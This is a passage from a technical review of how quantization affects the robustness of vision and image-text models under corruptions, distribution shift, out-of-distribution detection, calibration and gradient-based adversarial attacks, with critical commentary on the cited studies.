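| Standard deviation | 0.53 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 2.32 |

Changing Pillow's resizing from bilinear to nearest-neighbour lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for the FP32 model, 5.0 for the 8-bit model and 6.4 for the 2-bit model. A developer could easily make this change by accident when moving a model from a research computer to a phone. The 8-bit model's 5-point drop is larger than its loss from quantization in any of RobustMQ's corruption tests.

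Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantized models are more sensitive to preprocessing and that sensitivity generally falls as bits are added. The first claim is true of their models, but the second holds only between 2 and 4 bits. Across the four networks, the standard deviation was 1.48 to 1.98 at 4 bits and 1.46 to 1.98 at 8 bits, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 in FP32. If rounding caused the sensitivity, 8-bit models should be far closer to FP32 than 4-bit ones.

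The extra training is again the more likely cause. The FP32 ResNet-18 did best with OpenCV's bilinear resizing, while the 8-bit version did better with Pillow's. This suggests that the quantized models trained further on images from a different preprocessing pipeline and became specialised to it. If so, any network might become as sensitive after the same training, whatever its bit-width. Either way, Xiao and colleagues' advice to use the same preprocessing in deployment as in training is sound.

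### Quantization with and without retraining

In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) included models quantized to 8 bits without retraining. They adapted ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed each network in 15 ways, combining quantization, pruning and clustering, which makes groups of weights share one value. They used LiteRT, the successor to TensorFlow Lite, for the 8-bit conversion.

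Their test sets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, use the same corruptions as ImageNet-C. For each corruption c, they divided the compressed model's errors by those of its own original, added up over the severities s:

    CE_c = Σ_s E(compressed, s, c) / Σ_s E(original, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. The original therefore scores 100, and lower is better. The table gives averages over the three networks.

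| Version | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 mCE | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2 | 100 | 69.1 | 100 |
| Post-training quantization, 8 bits | 84.2 | 105.5 | 64.4 | 109.0 |
| Quantization-aware training, before conversion | 88.3 | 88.1 | 72.7 | 94.6 |
| The same, converted to 8 bits | 73.5 | 141.8 | 58.5 | 117.2 |
| Pruning and quantization-aware training, converted to 8 bits | 88.2 | 88.8 | 70.5 | 97.3 |

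Networks quantized to 8 bits after training made 5.5% more errors than the originals on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 9% more on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Errors on clean images rose by a larger percentage, about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on CIFAR-100. If the original misclassified half of the corrupted CIFAR-100 images, 9% more errors would be a loss of 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 points lost on clean images. There is no sign in these figures that quantization made the networks more sensitive to corruption in particular.

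Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness. Most of the improvement probably comes from additional training. The versions with lower mCE also had higher clean accuracy, and pruning alone, which involves further training but no quantization, had an mCE of 88.0 on CIFAR-10, about the same as quantization-aware training.

In the table, the final conversion after quantization-aware training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14.8 points, which is odd because this training is meant to make the conversion change little. With pruning added, the same conversion lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The large drop seems more likely to come from a fault in the conversion than from a real weakness of the method.

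Other architectures and lower bit-widths may behave differently. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that post-training quantization to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of DeiT image transformers by less than one point on clean ImageNet but by much more under the worst corruptions. In contrast, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) argues that quantization can improve the reliability of models that match images with text.

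### Counting people in corrupted pictures

The largest recent test of 8-bit conversion under corruption is on crowd counting, not image classification. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested 26 models on 2,432 test images from four datasets. They applied 23 corruptions at three severities, including blur of distant people, overexposure, haze, video compression and lost data packets. They corrected the true counts for corruptions that remove people from the picture, such as cropping.

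Every model was compiled with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks, in FP32, 16-bit floating point (FP16) and 8-bit integers. The 8-bit versions were not retrained. Their activation ranges were set using 100 to 690 clean training images per dataset, and some sensitive parts of the networks stayed at higher precision.

The error is the average number of people by which a model miscounts. Hasan and Peng measure the effect of corruption as the relative increase in that error:

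    relative degradation = (E_corrupted − E_clean) / E_clean

Relative degradation compares clean and corrupted errors at the same precision, so it separates the response to corruption from a general loss of accuracy. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, FP16 changed relative degradation by a median of 0.04 percentage points and 8-bit integers changed it by 1.91. The 8-bit version changed it more in 102 of the 104 combinations. So 8-bit conversion changes how a model responds to corruption, as well as its clean error.

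However, the change had no consistent direction. Relative degradation fell in 60 comparisons and rose in 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.141). Relative degradation can also fall when a model gets worse on corrupted images. On the dataset JHU-Crowd++, 8-bit conversion lowered the relative degradation of the small model ZIP-Pico from 11.9% to 4.8%. Its error on corrupted images rose from 85.0 to 95.8 people, but relative degradation fell because its error on clean images rose more, from 76.0 to 91.4.

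The average error on corrupted images, by contrast, rose after 8-bit conversion in 59 of Hasan and Peng's comparisons, fell in 43 and stayed the same to one decimal place in 2. This imbalance could also be chance. The typical effect of 8-bit conversion is therefore small and may be an increase or a decrease in error, which agrees with the classifier results.

Individual models can still become much less accurate on corrupted images. On ShanghaiTech B, a dataset of fairly sparse street scenes, 8-bit conversion barely changed the clean error of MCNN, the smallest model (18.3 to 18.2 people), but raised its average error on corrupted images from 41.9 to 52.4, which a test on clean images alone would not have revealed. Most of this increase probably came from cropped pictures, where MCNN had the largest change of any model. Averaged over all 26 models on that dataset, the relative degradation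 from cropping rose from 49% to 117%, while the median change over all 104 comparisons was only 0.3 points.

The type of corruption mattered far more than the precision. In FP32, blurring distant people raised the error by 99% on average, overexposure by 86%, haze by 84%, Gaussian noise by 82% and a cast shadow by 12%. 8-bit conversion made the most difference under blur and noise, with median changes of about 6 points in either direction.

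The best model can still depend on precision. On the dense crowds of ShanghaiTech A, STEERER-HRNet had the lowest error on corrupted images in FP32 (68.9 people), but PET had the lowest at 8 bits (69.9), because conversion made STEERER-HRNet worse and PET slightly better. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, the 8-bit version was slower than FP16 in 17 of the 104 cases and used more energy in 13 of those 17. Hasan and Peng describe their benchmark as a controlled stress test, since all the corruptions are artificial and they did not test combinations such as low light with motion blur.

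## New styles, unfamiliar objects and misleading backgrounds

Noise, blur and fog degrade a picture, but even sharp, clean pictures can differ from a classifier's training photographs. In a natural shift, the categories stay the same but the style, source or difficulty of the pictures changes, as when a dog appears in a pencil sketch. A picture may also show something outside all of the model's categories, and the model should then detect that none of them fits. Finally, a familiar animal may stand in an unusual place, which misleads a model that has learned to use the background as a clue, known as a spurious cue.

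Four variants of ImageNet often serve as tests of natural shift:

- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, collected in much the same way as the originals.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-A has unaltered photographs that a classifier got wrong.

### New cameras and new styles

Quantization to 8 bits seems to add little to the harm from a natural shift. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) trained five ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, on Amazon product photographs of 31 kinds of office object, then tested them on webcam and digital SLR pictures of the same kinds of object. The shift lowered the accuracy of the FP32 networks by between 14 and 26 points. Static post-training quantization to 8 bits lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points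 on average.

Quantization also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on Amazon photographs held out from training, so the quantized networks lost no more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. The held-out set had only about 280 photographs, so a single photograph changes accuracy by 0.36 points, and the difference between 1.2 and 1.5 points is too small to be meaningful.

Shen and colleagues recommend quantization over pruning and over distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Pruning or distilling ResNet-50 to about half its size lowered accuracy on the new cameras by about 13 points, even though 8-bit quantization shrinks a network further, to a quarter of its size. The FP32 ResNet-50 scored 68.9% on webcam pictures in one set of experiments and 72.5% in another, so separate training runs can differ by several points, but that is too little to explain a 13-point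 drop. Hooker and colleagues also found that heavy pruning made networks more sensitive to shifted data.

Lower precision does more damage, at least in transformers. *Recti-Q*, a paper on repairing quantized models for robots, used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It trained each model on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. With 4-bit weights, the transformer DeiT-S kept its accuracy of 96.4% on familiar styles but fell from 68.6% to 64.6% on sketches. This was the largest loss on PACS, and the next largest were between 1.2 and 1.4 points.

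The same paper reports that ResNet-50 lost only 0.04 points on sketches. However, the network's file stayed at 90.03 megabytes after quantization, so the software probably left its convolution weights in FP32. The result is therefore not evidence that convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit quantization.

Accuracy losses are large at very low precision. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, the accuracy of the image transformer ViT-B on ImageNet-R fell from 55.9% with 6-bit weights and activations to 42.5% with 3-bit ones. On ImageNet-Sketch, it fell from 40.1% to 25.0%.

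### Recognising unfamiliar objects

A classifier with a thousand categories always chooses one of them, even when the pictured object belongs to none. Out-of-distribution detection gives each picture a score and flags the picture if the score is too low. The simplest score is the highest probability the model gives any category. If a model's top prediction is "husky" at 97% for one picture and "teapot" at 21% for another, a threshold of 50% flags only the second. This works only if the model is less confident about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones, and quantization changes its confidence.

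Kuang and Wong (2026) tested this score on small image transformers in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*. They quantized the models with RepQ-ViT, a post-training method, and averaged each result over three random seeds. At 6 bits, the models lost about one point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At 4 bits for both weights and activations, they lost 12 to 17 points.

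Detection also got much worse at 4 bits, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance averaged 17.5% over five sets of unfamiliar pictures. The area fell by 15.0 points for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 categories, and by 9.5 points for a ViT trained only on the usual thousand. For DeiT3, a newer training recipe, it fell by 19.2 and 12.0 points respectively.

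Kuang and Wong suggest that large-scale pretraining makes detection less robust to quantization, and that data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures) may be a better choice. Their evidence comes from two pairs of models. In the DeiT3 pair, the pretrained model was 3.3 points behind in FP32 and 10.5 points behind at 4 bits, but the two models also differed in augmentation and training length, so pretraining may not be the cause. The ViT pair is a cleaner comparison, and there the pretrained model still did better at 4 bits, although its lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

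The proposed mechanism is that a few image patches with very large activations might take up most of the quantizer's range and leave too little detail for the rest. This is only a hypothesis, because the evidence for it is a set of attention maps for two example pictures. The large loss of accuracy is a simpler partial explanation, since a model that has become much worse at recognising familiar objects is also likely to have less informative confidence.

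### Models that match images with text

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, classifies pictures without a fixed list of categories. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. Training used pictures from the web with their captions, and pulled the vectors of matching pairs together while pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's:

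    score_k = τ · (v · t_k)
    p_k = exp(score_k) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

Here v is the image vector and t_k is the text vector for category k, both scaled to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The score scale τ is a single number, learned in training, that sets how strongly differences between cosines affect the probabilities.

Suppose the cosine is 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", and τ is 100. The scores are 28 and 25, which gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If rounding shrinks the difference between the cosines from 0.03 to 0.02, the probability falls to 88%, but the answer is still "dog". Raising τ to 150 brings it back to 95%. Changing τ multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can correct the model's confidence but never changes its answers.

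Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues published the largest study of quantization in such models, *Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?*, in 2025 and expanded it in 2026 as *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*. The first version includes 4,560 evaluations, mostly of CLIP models trained on web images from either OpenAI's own WIT dataset or the public LAION dataset. The expanded version covers ten models, nine with image transformers and one with the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

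They quantized each model with 16 strategies, using 8-bit activations and weights of 8, 6 or 4 bits. They quantized either the image network alone or both networks, and repeated everything with three random seeds and three caption datasets, using 1,000 pictures for each quantized model. This produced 8,640 quantized models, and 82 tests on each gave about 708,000 runs. The many runs make the averages precise, but they all come from the same ten models, so other models may behave differently.

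The study simulated quantization, partly because existing low-precision software was slow. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, one CLIP model took 19.6 milliseconds per batch in FP32 and 81.1 with an 8-bit software library. The study therefore measures how rounding affects reliability but provides little evidence about speed.

Failure rates differed greatly between strategies. Bouguerra and colleagues counted a run as failed if it lost more than 5% of the original model's accuracy. Simple post-training quantization failed in 62.0% of runs, and adding a rotation to spread out large values cut this to 5.6%. Quantization-aware training with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to each weight matrix, failed in 42.4%. No runs failed when rotation was combined with learned step sizes.

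### Confidence and the score scale

The effect of quantization on calibration depended on whether the model was underconfident or overconfident beforehand. In the first version of the study, the models trained on WIT were underconfident, and basic quantization-aware training lowered their expected calibration error by 15% on average. The models trained on LAION were overconfident, and the same training made their calibration worse, even in runs that lost less than 2% of their accuracy.

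Bouguerra and colleagues found that this training lowered very high confidences and raised low ones, whether or not the model's accuracy justified the change. Raising low confidences helps a model that was underconfident in its uncertain answers but harms one that was already overconfident in them.

In the enlarged study, quantizing the text network as well as the image network damaged calibration. A likely reason is that each category has only one text vector, so a rounding error in it affects that category's score for every image. Developers can often avoid this risk. If the categories are fixed, they can compute the text vectors once at full precision, store them, and run only the image network on the device.

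Retuning τ after quantization corrected much of the calibration error, and it helped most where quantization had done the most harm. It is a simple fix, like the correction Khan and T fitted to a quantized language model. The choice of caption data also affected calibration far more than accuracy, and a curated caption collection did less harm than noisier ones.

### Detection with image-text models

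Image-text models can detect unfamiliar objects in other ways. One score uses the similarity between the picture and the closest category name. Another also compares the picture with the names of things outside the model's categories, and flags it as unfamiliar if those fit better. In the first version of the study, scores based on the model's final confidence failed badly for quantized LAION models, but those based on similarity to names remained reliable. Rounding had distorted the sizes of the outputs more than the underlying vectors.

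The enlarged study reports that detection can improve after quantization, depending on which runs are included. Bouguerra and colleagues give results for all runs and for only those that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on familiar pictures. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percent, with 8-bit weights and activations. Each range goes from the worst of the 16 strategies to the best.

| Model | All runs | Runs losing under 2% accuracy |
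|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | −2.6 to +0.1 | +2.5 to +18.3 |
| CoCa ViT-B/32 | −3.4 to +0.7 | −1.6 to +0.8 |
| ALIGN | −3.6 to +0.7 | −0.9 to +0.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | −2.7 to +0.6 | −1.2 to +0.6 |

Only ConvNeXt gained much, and only after filtering. Removing bad quantizations is reasonable if a developer would discard them anyway. But each result comes from a particular pair of datasets, so the filter also gives more weight to the datasets on which a model kept its accuracy, which may explain part of ConvNeXt's gain. The filter kept 48% of the 8-bit results but only 12% of the results with 4-bit weights.

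Bouguerra and colleagues also argue that detection is more robust than accuracy, because a line fitted through 466,000 results shows detection changing only 0.43 times as much as accuracy. However, a model ruined by quantization loses nearly all of its accuracy, while its detection AUROC falls only to 0.5, a relative loss of 44% if it started at 0.9. If both changes are relative, as elsewhere in the study, the slope would therefore be about 0.43 even if detection and accuracy collapsed together.

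### Corruptions, styles and backgrounds

Quantization raised the accuracy of the image-text models on corrupted pictures by an average of 8.9% in relative terms, so a model with 70% accuracy would rise to about 76%. The test used CIFAR-10 pictures with four corruptions (Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness and contrast) at the middle of five severity levels. Accuracy fell slightly on the natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A).

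The study tested the effect of spurious cues with CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The gap between a model's accuracy on the two groups measures how much worse it performs without the usual background. The table shows the results of quantization-aware training in the first version of the study.

| Training data and precision | Usual background (%) | Unusual background (%) | Gap (points) |
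|---|---|---|---|
| WIT, FP32 | 83.1 | 66.4 | 16.7 |
| WIT, quantized | 82.5 | 64.6 | 17.9 |
| LAION, FP32 | 84.0 | 60.9 | 23.1 |
| LAION, quantized | 82.5 | 57.7 | 24.8 |

In the enlarged study, simple post-training quantization widened the gap by 2.6 points with 8-bit weights and activations and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

Bouguerra and colleagues conclude that quantized models rely more on spurious cues, but there is another possible explanation. Animals in unusual places are harder to recognise, so the model's margins on them are probably smaller and rounding changes more of its answers. The accuracy gap between usual and unusual places would then widen even if the model relied on the background no more than before. Comparing animals in unusual places with equally difficult pictures of animals in usual places would help to separate the two explanations.

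### Strong and weak features

Bouguerra and colleagues explain most of these results by a single effect, in which rounding drowns the weak parts of the image vector and leaves the strong parts intact. To measure this, they collected the vectors that a full-precision model produced for ImageNet's validation photographs. They then applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the directions in which the vectors vary and orders them from strongest to weakest. The place of a direction in this order is its rank, so a high rank means a weak direction. For each direction k they computed a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

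    SQNR_k = 10 · log₁₀( signal_k / error_k )

The signal is the variance of the original vectors along direction k, and the error is the average squared difference between the original and quantized vectors along that direction. Suppose the error is 0.02 in every direction. A strong direction with a variance of 1 then has a ratio of 17 decibels. A weak one with a variance of 0.01 has a ratio of −3 decibels, so the error is twice as large as the signal.

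They found this pattern, with the ratio collapsing in the weak directions and the quantized models depending more on the strongest ones. Rotation limits the damage because it allows a smaller step size. Halving the step size cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises every ratio by 6 decibels, which would lift the weak direction in the example from −3 to 3 decibels.

The analysis covers only ordinary ImageNet photographs, however. It supports the claim that rounding destroys weak directions first, as any error of similar size in all directions would. It is conjecture that weak directions carry fine detail, and that losing them makes a model handle noise better and unusual backgrounds worse. Removing the weak directions from a full-precision model and repeating the corruption and background tests would check this directly.

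The two versions of the study also differ on which details rounding removes. In the first, it destroys the fine shapes of objects and pushes the model towards coarse background textures, which would explain the wider gap on CounterAnimal. In the second, it removes the fine textures that made ConvNeXt overconfident about unfamiliar objects, and pushes the model towards overall shape. Both could be true of different networks, but an explanation that fits either outcome is little help in predicting how another network will behave.

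### Why convolutional networks lost accuracy under corruption

The 8.9% gain contrasts with RobustMQ's results for convolutional networks, where all eleven 8-bit models lost accuracy on corrupted images. The filter alone can't explain the difference, because ten of those models were more accurate than their originals on clean images and would have passed the filter.

A better explanation is the choice of test pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them for a model that expects 224 pixels stretches each pixel over a 7 × 7 block. Such pictures have little fine detail for rounding to destroy. Bouguerra and colleagues themselves found that low-resolution datasets benefited more from quantization. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, quantization-aware training also reduced convolutional networks' errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 12% before the final conversion to 8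 bits.

The additional training may matter as much. Many of the strategies for image-text models included fine-tuning the quantized model, some with distillation, which trains it to reproduce the outputs of its full-precision original. As with RobustMQ, separating the two effects would require a full-precision copy with the same fine-tuning.

Image transformers that were not fine-tuned lost accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* measured ViT-B on all 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

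| Bits for weights and activations | 32 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under corruption (%) | 55.6 | 54.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 28.4 |

The 6-bit and 4-bit results are close because the 3-bit and 4-bit models used a different, probably better quantizer. The corruptions reduced the model's margins by 46% but did not enlarge its rounding errors, so rounding could change more answers, as in the earlier fog calculation.

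In the *Recti-Q* tests, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 79.9% on clean ImageNet pictures in FP32, 78.9% with 4-bit weights and 73.6% with 3-bit weights. Its average accuracy on the four corruptions that harmed the 4-bit model most was 34.0%, 29.5% and 12.1%, respectively. Going from 4 to 3 bits lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on clean pictures and 17.4 points on corrupted ones.

These results make it unlikely that rounding itself benefits transformers or image-text models. The gain in the study by Bouguerra and colleagues probably depends on fine-tuning, low-resolution images or both.

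Spare capacity could also protect large models, because a network with more weights than it needs can lose some precision and still keep what it has learned. With 4-bit weights, detection fell by at most 5.0% for a large CLIP model trained on LAION and by up to 25.1% for a smaller one trained on the same data. Larger models seem to have this advantage only at low precision. In the 8-bit tests by Shen and colleagues, ResNet-152 lost as much accuracy on new cameras as ResNet-18, which has about a fifth as many weights.

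## Inputs designed to cause errors

A budget ε limits how much an attacker can change an input to make a model err. Two common measures of the change are L∞ distance and L2 distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7.

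In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and usually uses its gradients to alter the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or alters the input using a different model and hopes it also causes an error in the target model. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack might lower the accuracy further.

### Why gradient-based tests can mislead

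The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) change each pixel according to the gradient of the loss. Rounding activations makes the network's output a step function of its input, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for rounded weights in quantization-aware training. Exact gradients would therefore give an attack no direction in which to change the input, and even a very fragile network would look robust.

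Attack software usually replaces the gradient of rounding, which is zero almost everywhere, with the straight-through estimator. DoReFa, for example, clips activations at 1, so a substitute gradient that accounts for the clipping passes nothing back to the pixels from an activation of 1.5, while one that ignores the clipping does. Two testers using different substitutes could therefore measure different robustness for the same network.

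When only the weights are rounded, the output still varies continuously with the pixels rather than in steps, because the weights stay fixed while the attacker changes the picture. The software can compute the output's gradient exactly.

### Half a pixel level

Xiao and colleagues attacked their quantized ImageNet classifiers with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks that sets its own step sizes. The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of ResNet-50 quantized with PACT. The single-step and PGD rows use a budget of 0.5/255. The last row gives the percentage of pictures that the model classified correctly under every attack at its smallest budget.

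| Attack | FP32 | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.63 | 77.06 | 77.02 | 76.80 |
| FGSM | 45.57 | 47.20 | 50.28 | 57.76 |
| PGD | 25.28 | 27.84 | 33.10 | 44.30 |
| Worst case | 3.01 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 13.71 |

All eleven 4-bit models had higher worst-case accuracy than their FP32 originals, by 0.5 to 10.7 points, but the protection is small in practice. The best, the 4-bit ResNet-50 in the table, still misclassified about 82% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, and at the medium and large budgets every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. An ordinary image file also cannot store a change as small as half a level, so an attacker would have to feed the altered numbers directly into the network.

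At a budget 16 times larger, the CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues found the opposite, with 4-bit activations roughly halving accuracy under FGSM.

One explanation is that rounding removes small disturbances and enlarges large ones. In the layer that Lin and colleagues measured, rounding began to enlarge disturbances at about 3/255, which is between the two attack budgets. The other explanation is that gradient masking weakened the attacks on the quantized models.

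RobustMQ's results may reflect gradient masking. With 2-bit numbers, the ResNet-18 trained with LSQ did better than the one trained with DoReFa under FGSM (46.85% versus 37.66%) and PGD (33.01% versus 26.61%), but its worst-case result was lower (3.73% versus 5.55%). The simpler attacks probably exaggerated LSQ's robustness more than DoReFa's.

Neither explanation fits the 8-bit results well. With DoReFa and PACT, ResNet-50's worst-case accuracy rose from 3.0% to about 6.2%, although 8-bit rounding errors are tiny. The quantized models' additional training may explain this increase, and may also explain their results on corrupted images.

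### Signs of masking

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) compared attacks that use gradients with attacks that do not. They trained small 1- to 4-bit convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with both weights and activations quantized.

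| Attack | Uses gradients | FP32 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 |
| FGSM | Yes | 12 | 66 | 19 | 18 |
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | Yes | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| SPSA | No | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | No | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 |

FGSM, BIM and SPSA had an L∞ budget of about 0.03, close to 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner and ZOO attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest L2 change that causes an error.

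The 2-bit network kept 83% accuracy under the ZOO attack but 0% under SPSA, so its resistance to ZOO did not mean it was robust. ZOO estimates the gradient by moving one pixel up and down by a small amount h and dividing the change in the output by 2h. Quantized activations change in steps, which can make this estimate too low or too high. With h = 0.01 and a 4-bit grid with a step size of 1/7, moving an activation of 0.30 up and down by h doesn't change its quantized value, so the estimated slope is 0. Moving an activation of 0.35 by the same amount crosses the rounding threshold at 0.357, so the estimate is (1/7)/0.02, or about 7, although the average slope is 1. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions, and Bernhard and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it is designed for noisy functions.

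With only the weights quantized, the ZOO attack reduced accuracy to 0% at every bit-width, as it did in FP32. Masking in these networks therefore came from rounding the activations.

The results are also evidence against the idea that low precision makes large attacks worse. With 2 to 4 bits, accuracy under FGSM was 17% to 19%, compared with 12% in FP32. Lin and colleagues had found large accuracy losses at a similar perturbation budget, so the effect of rounding under a strong attack probably depends on the network and its training.

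### Rescaling the gradients

Gradient masking can also have a cause unrelated to the staircase shape of the quantization function. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) studied binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. These networks can produce logits so large that the attack has almost no gradient to follow.

The gradient with respect to the pixels is the product of two factors:

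    gradient = (p − y) · J

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels. The vector p contains the model's probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the model is completely confident in the correct class, p equals y and the gradient is zero. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 110 higher, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for FP32 to store and rounds to zero.

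Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the logits by a small number β before computing the probabilities. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so an input that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. With β = 0.05, the gap in the example shrinks to 5.5 and the wrong class gets a probability of 0.4%, which is enough for a usable gradient. One way they choose β is to make the average singular value of the scaled Jacobian about 1, so that signals pass through the network without growing or shrinking much. The other is to search for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the picture.

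The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 20 steps per attack. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point near the picture. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FP32 | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
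| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

The fully binary VGG-16 seemed to be among the most robust classifiers under ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, with 78% accuracy, but rescaling the logits reduced its accuracy under attack to nearly zero.

The length of the sign vector that PGD uses also supports the explanation. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, and a vector of 3,072 signs has a length of about 55.4. For 500 correctly classified images, the average length for the ResNet-18 with binary weights was 43.9 before rescaling and 55.5 after. An average of 43.9 is what one would expect if the gradient were exactly zero for about a fifth of the images, and PGD with 20 restarts failed on 18%.

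The size of the logits depends on a network's design, which may explain why Bernhard and colleagues found no masking in networks with binary weights and FP32 activations. Gupta and Ajanthan themselves found no masking in binary ImageNet classifiers, which ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks fooled completely. Those classifiers keep their first and last layers in floating point and rescale the outputs of several layers.

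Gupta and Ajanthan's results also suggest caution about the worst-case figures in RobustMQ. AutoAttack uses a loss function designed to avoid vanishing gradients. In their tests, the fully binary ResNet-18 kept 6.32% accuracy under an attack with this loss, 21.45% under an attack that uses no gradients, and 0.03% under rescaled PGD. An apparent gain of a few points under AutoAttack could therefore disappear under a better attack. The 10.7-point gain for the 4-bit ResNet-50 is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a different budget and dataset. Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary networks, though they expected the same weakness in networks with more bits.

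Adversarial training made the comparison more informative, because accuracy no longer fell to zero. Under the most effective version of the rescaled attack, three versions of ResNet-18 with binary weights were less robust than the full-precision network, keeping between 39.3% and 42.1% accuracy compared with 47.2%.

### How far the attacker has to go

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, argues that even if an attack always succeeds, it may need a larger change to the input when the network is quantized. The researchers trained networks at 1 to 16 bits with DoReFa and attacked each one directly.

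On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20 to 0.1% or less at every precision. The average L2 size of its changes to the images was 0.111 for the FP32 network, 0.155 at 8 bits, 0.249 at 4 bits, 0.360 at 2 bits and 0.822 at 1 bit. If spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.822 alters each pixel value by about 4 levels, and a change of 0.111 alters it by about half a level. The attack needed larger changes at lower precision, but even the largest of these would be difficult to see.

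The attack settings may explain part of the difference. The researchers required the wrong class to lead by 5 in the logits, which is harder to achieve in a network whose logits are small. Bernhard and colleagues required no lead, and only their 1-bit network needed a noticeably larger change, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.58 in FP32 and 0.60 at 2 and 4 bits.

The Fraunhofer researchers also used the Boundary Attack, which starts from a random picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original. This attack also ended with larger changes for the 1-bit ResNet-20 than for the FP32 network (2.816 against 2.387). However, they stopped it after 12 steps, when the changes it made to fool the FP32 network were still more than 20 times larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The figures therefore measure how quickly the attack improves, and are poor evidence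 about the smallest change that would work.

Their FGSM results are the clearest case of an effect that rounding cannot explain. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), accuracy was 11.9% in FP32, 13.7% at 1 bit, 29.2% at 4 bits and 36.7% at 16 bits. Rounding errors hardly matter at 16 bits, yet the 16-bit network looked three times as robust as the FP32 one. Training each network from scratch, or DoReFa's clipping, which blocks the gradient for large activations, is a more likely cause than the number of bits.

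### Attacks prepared on another model

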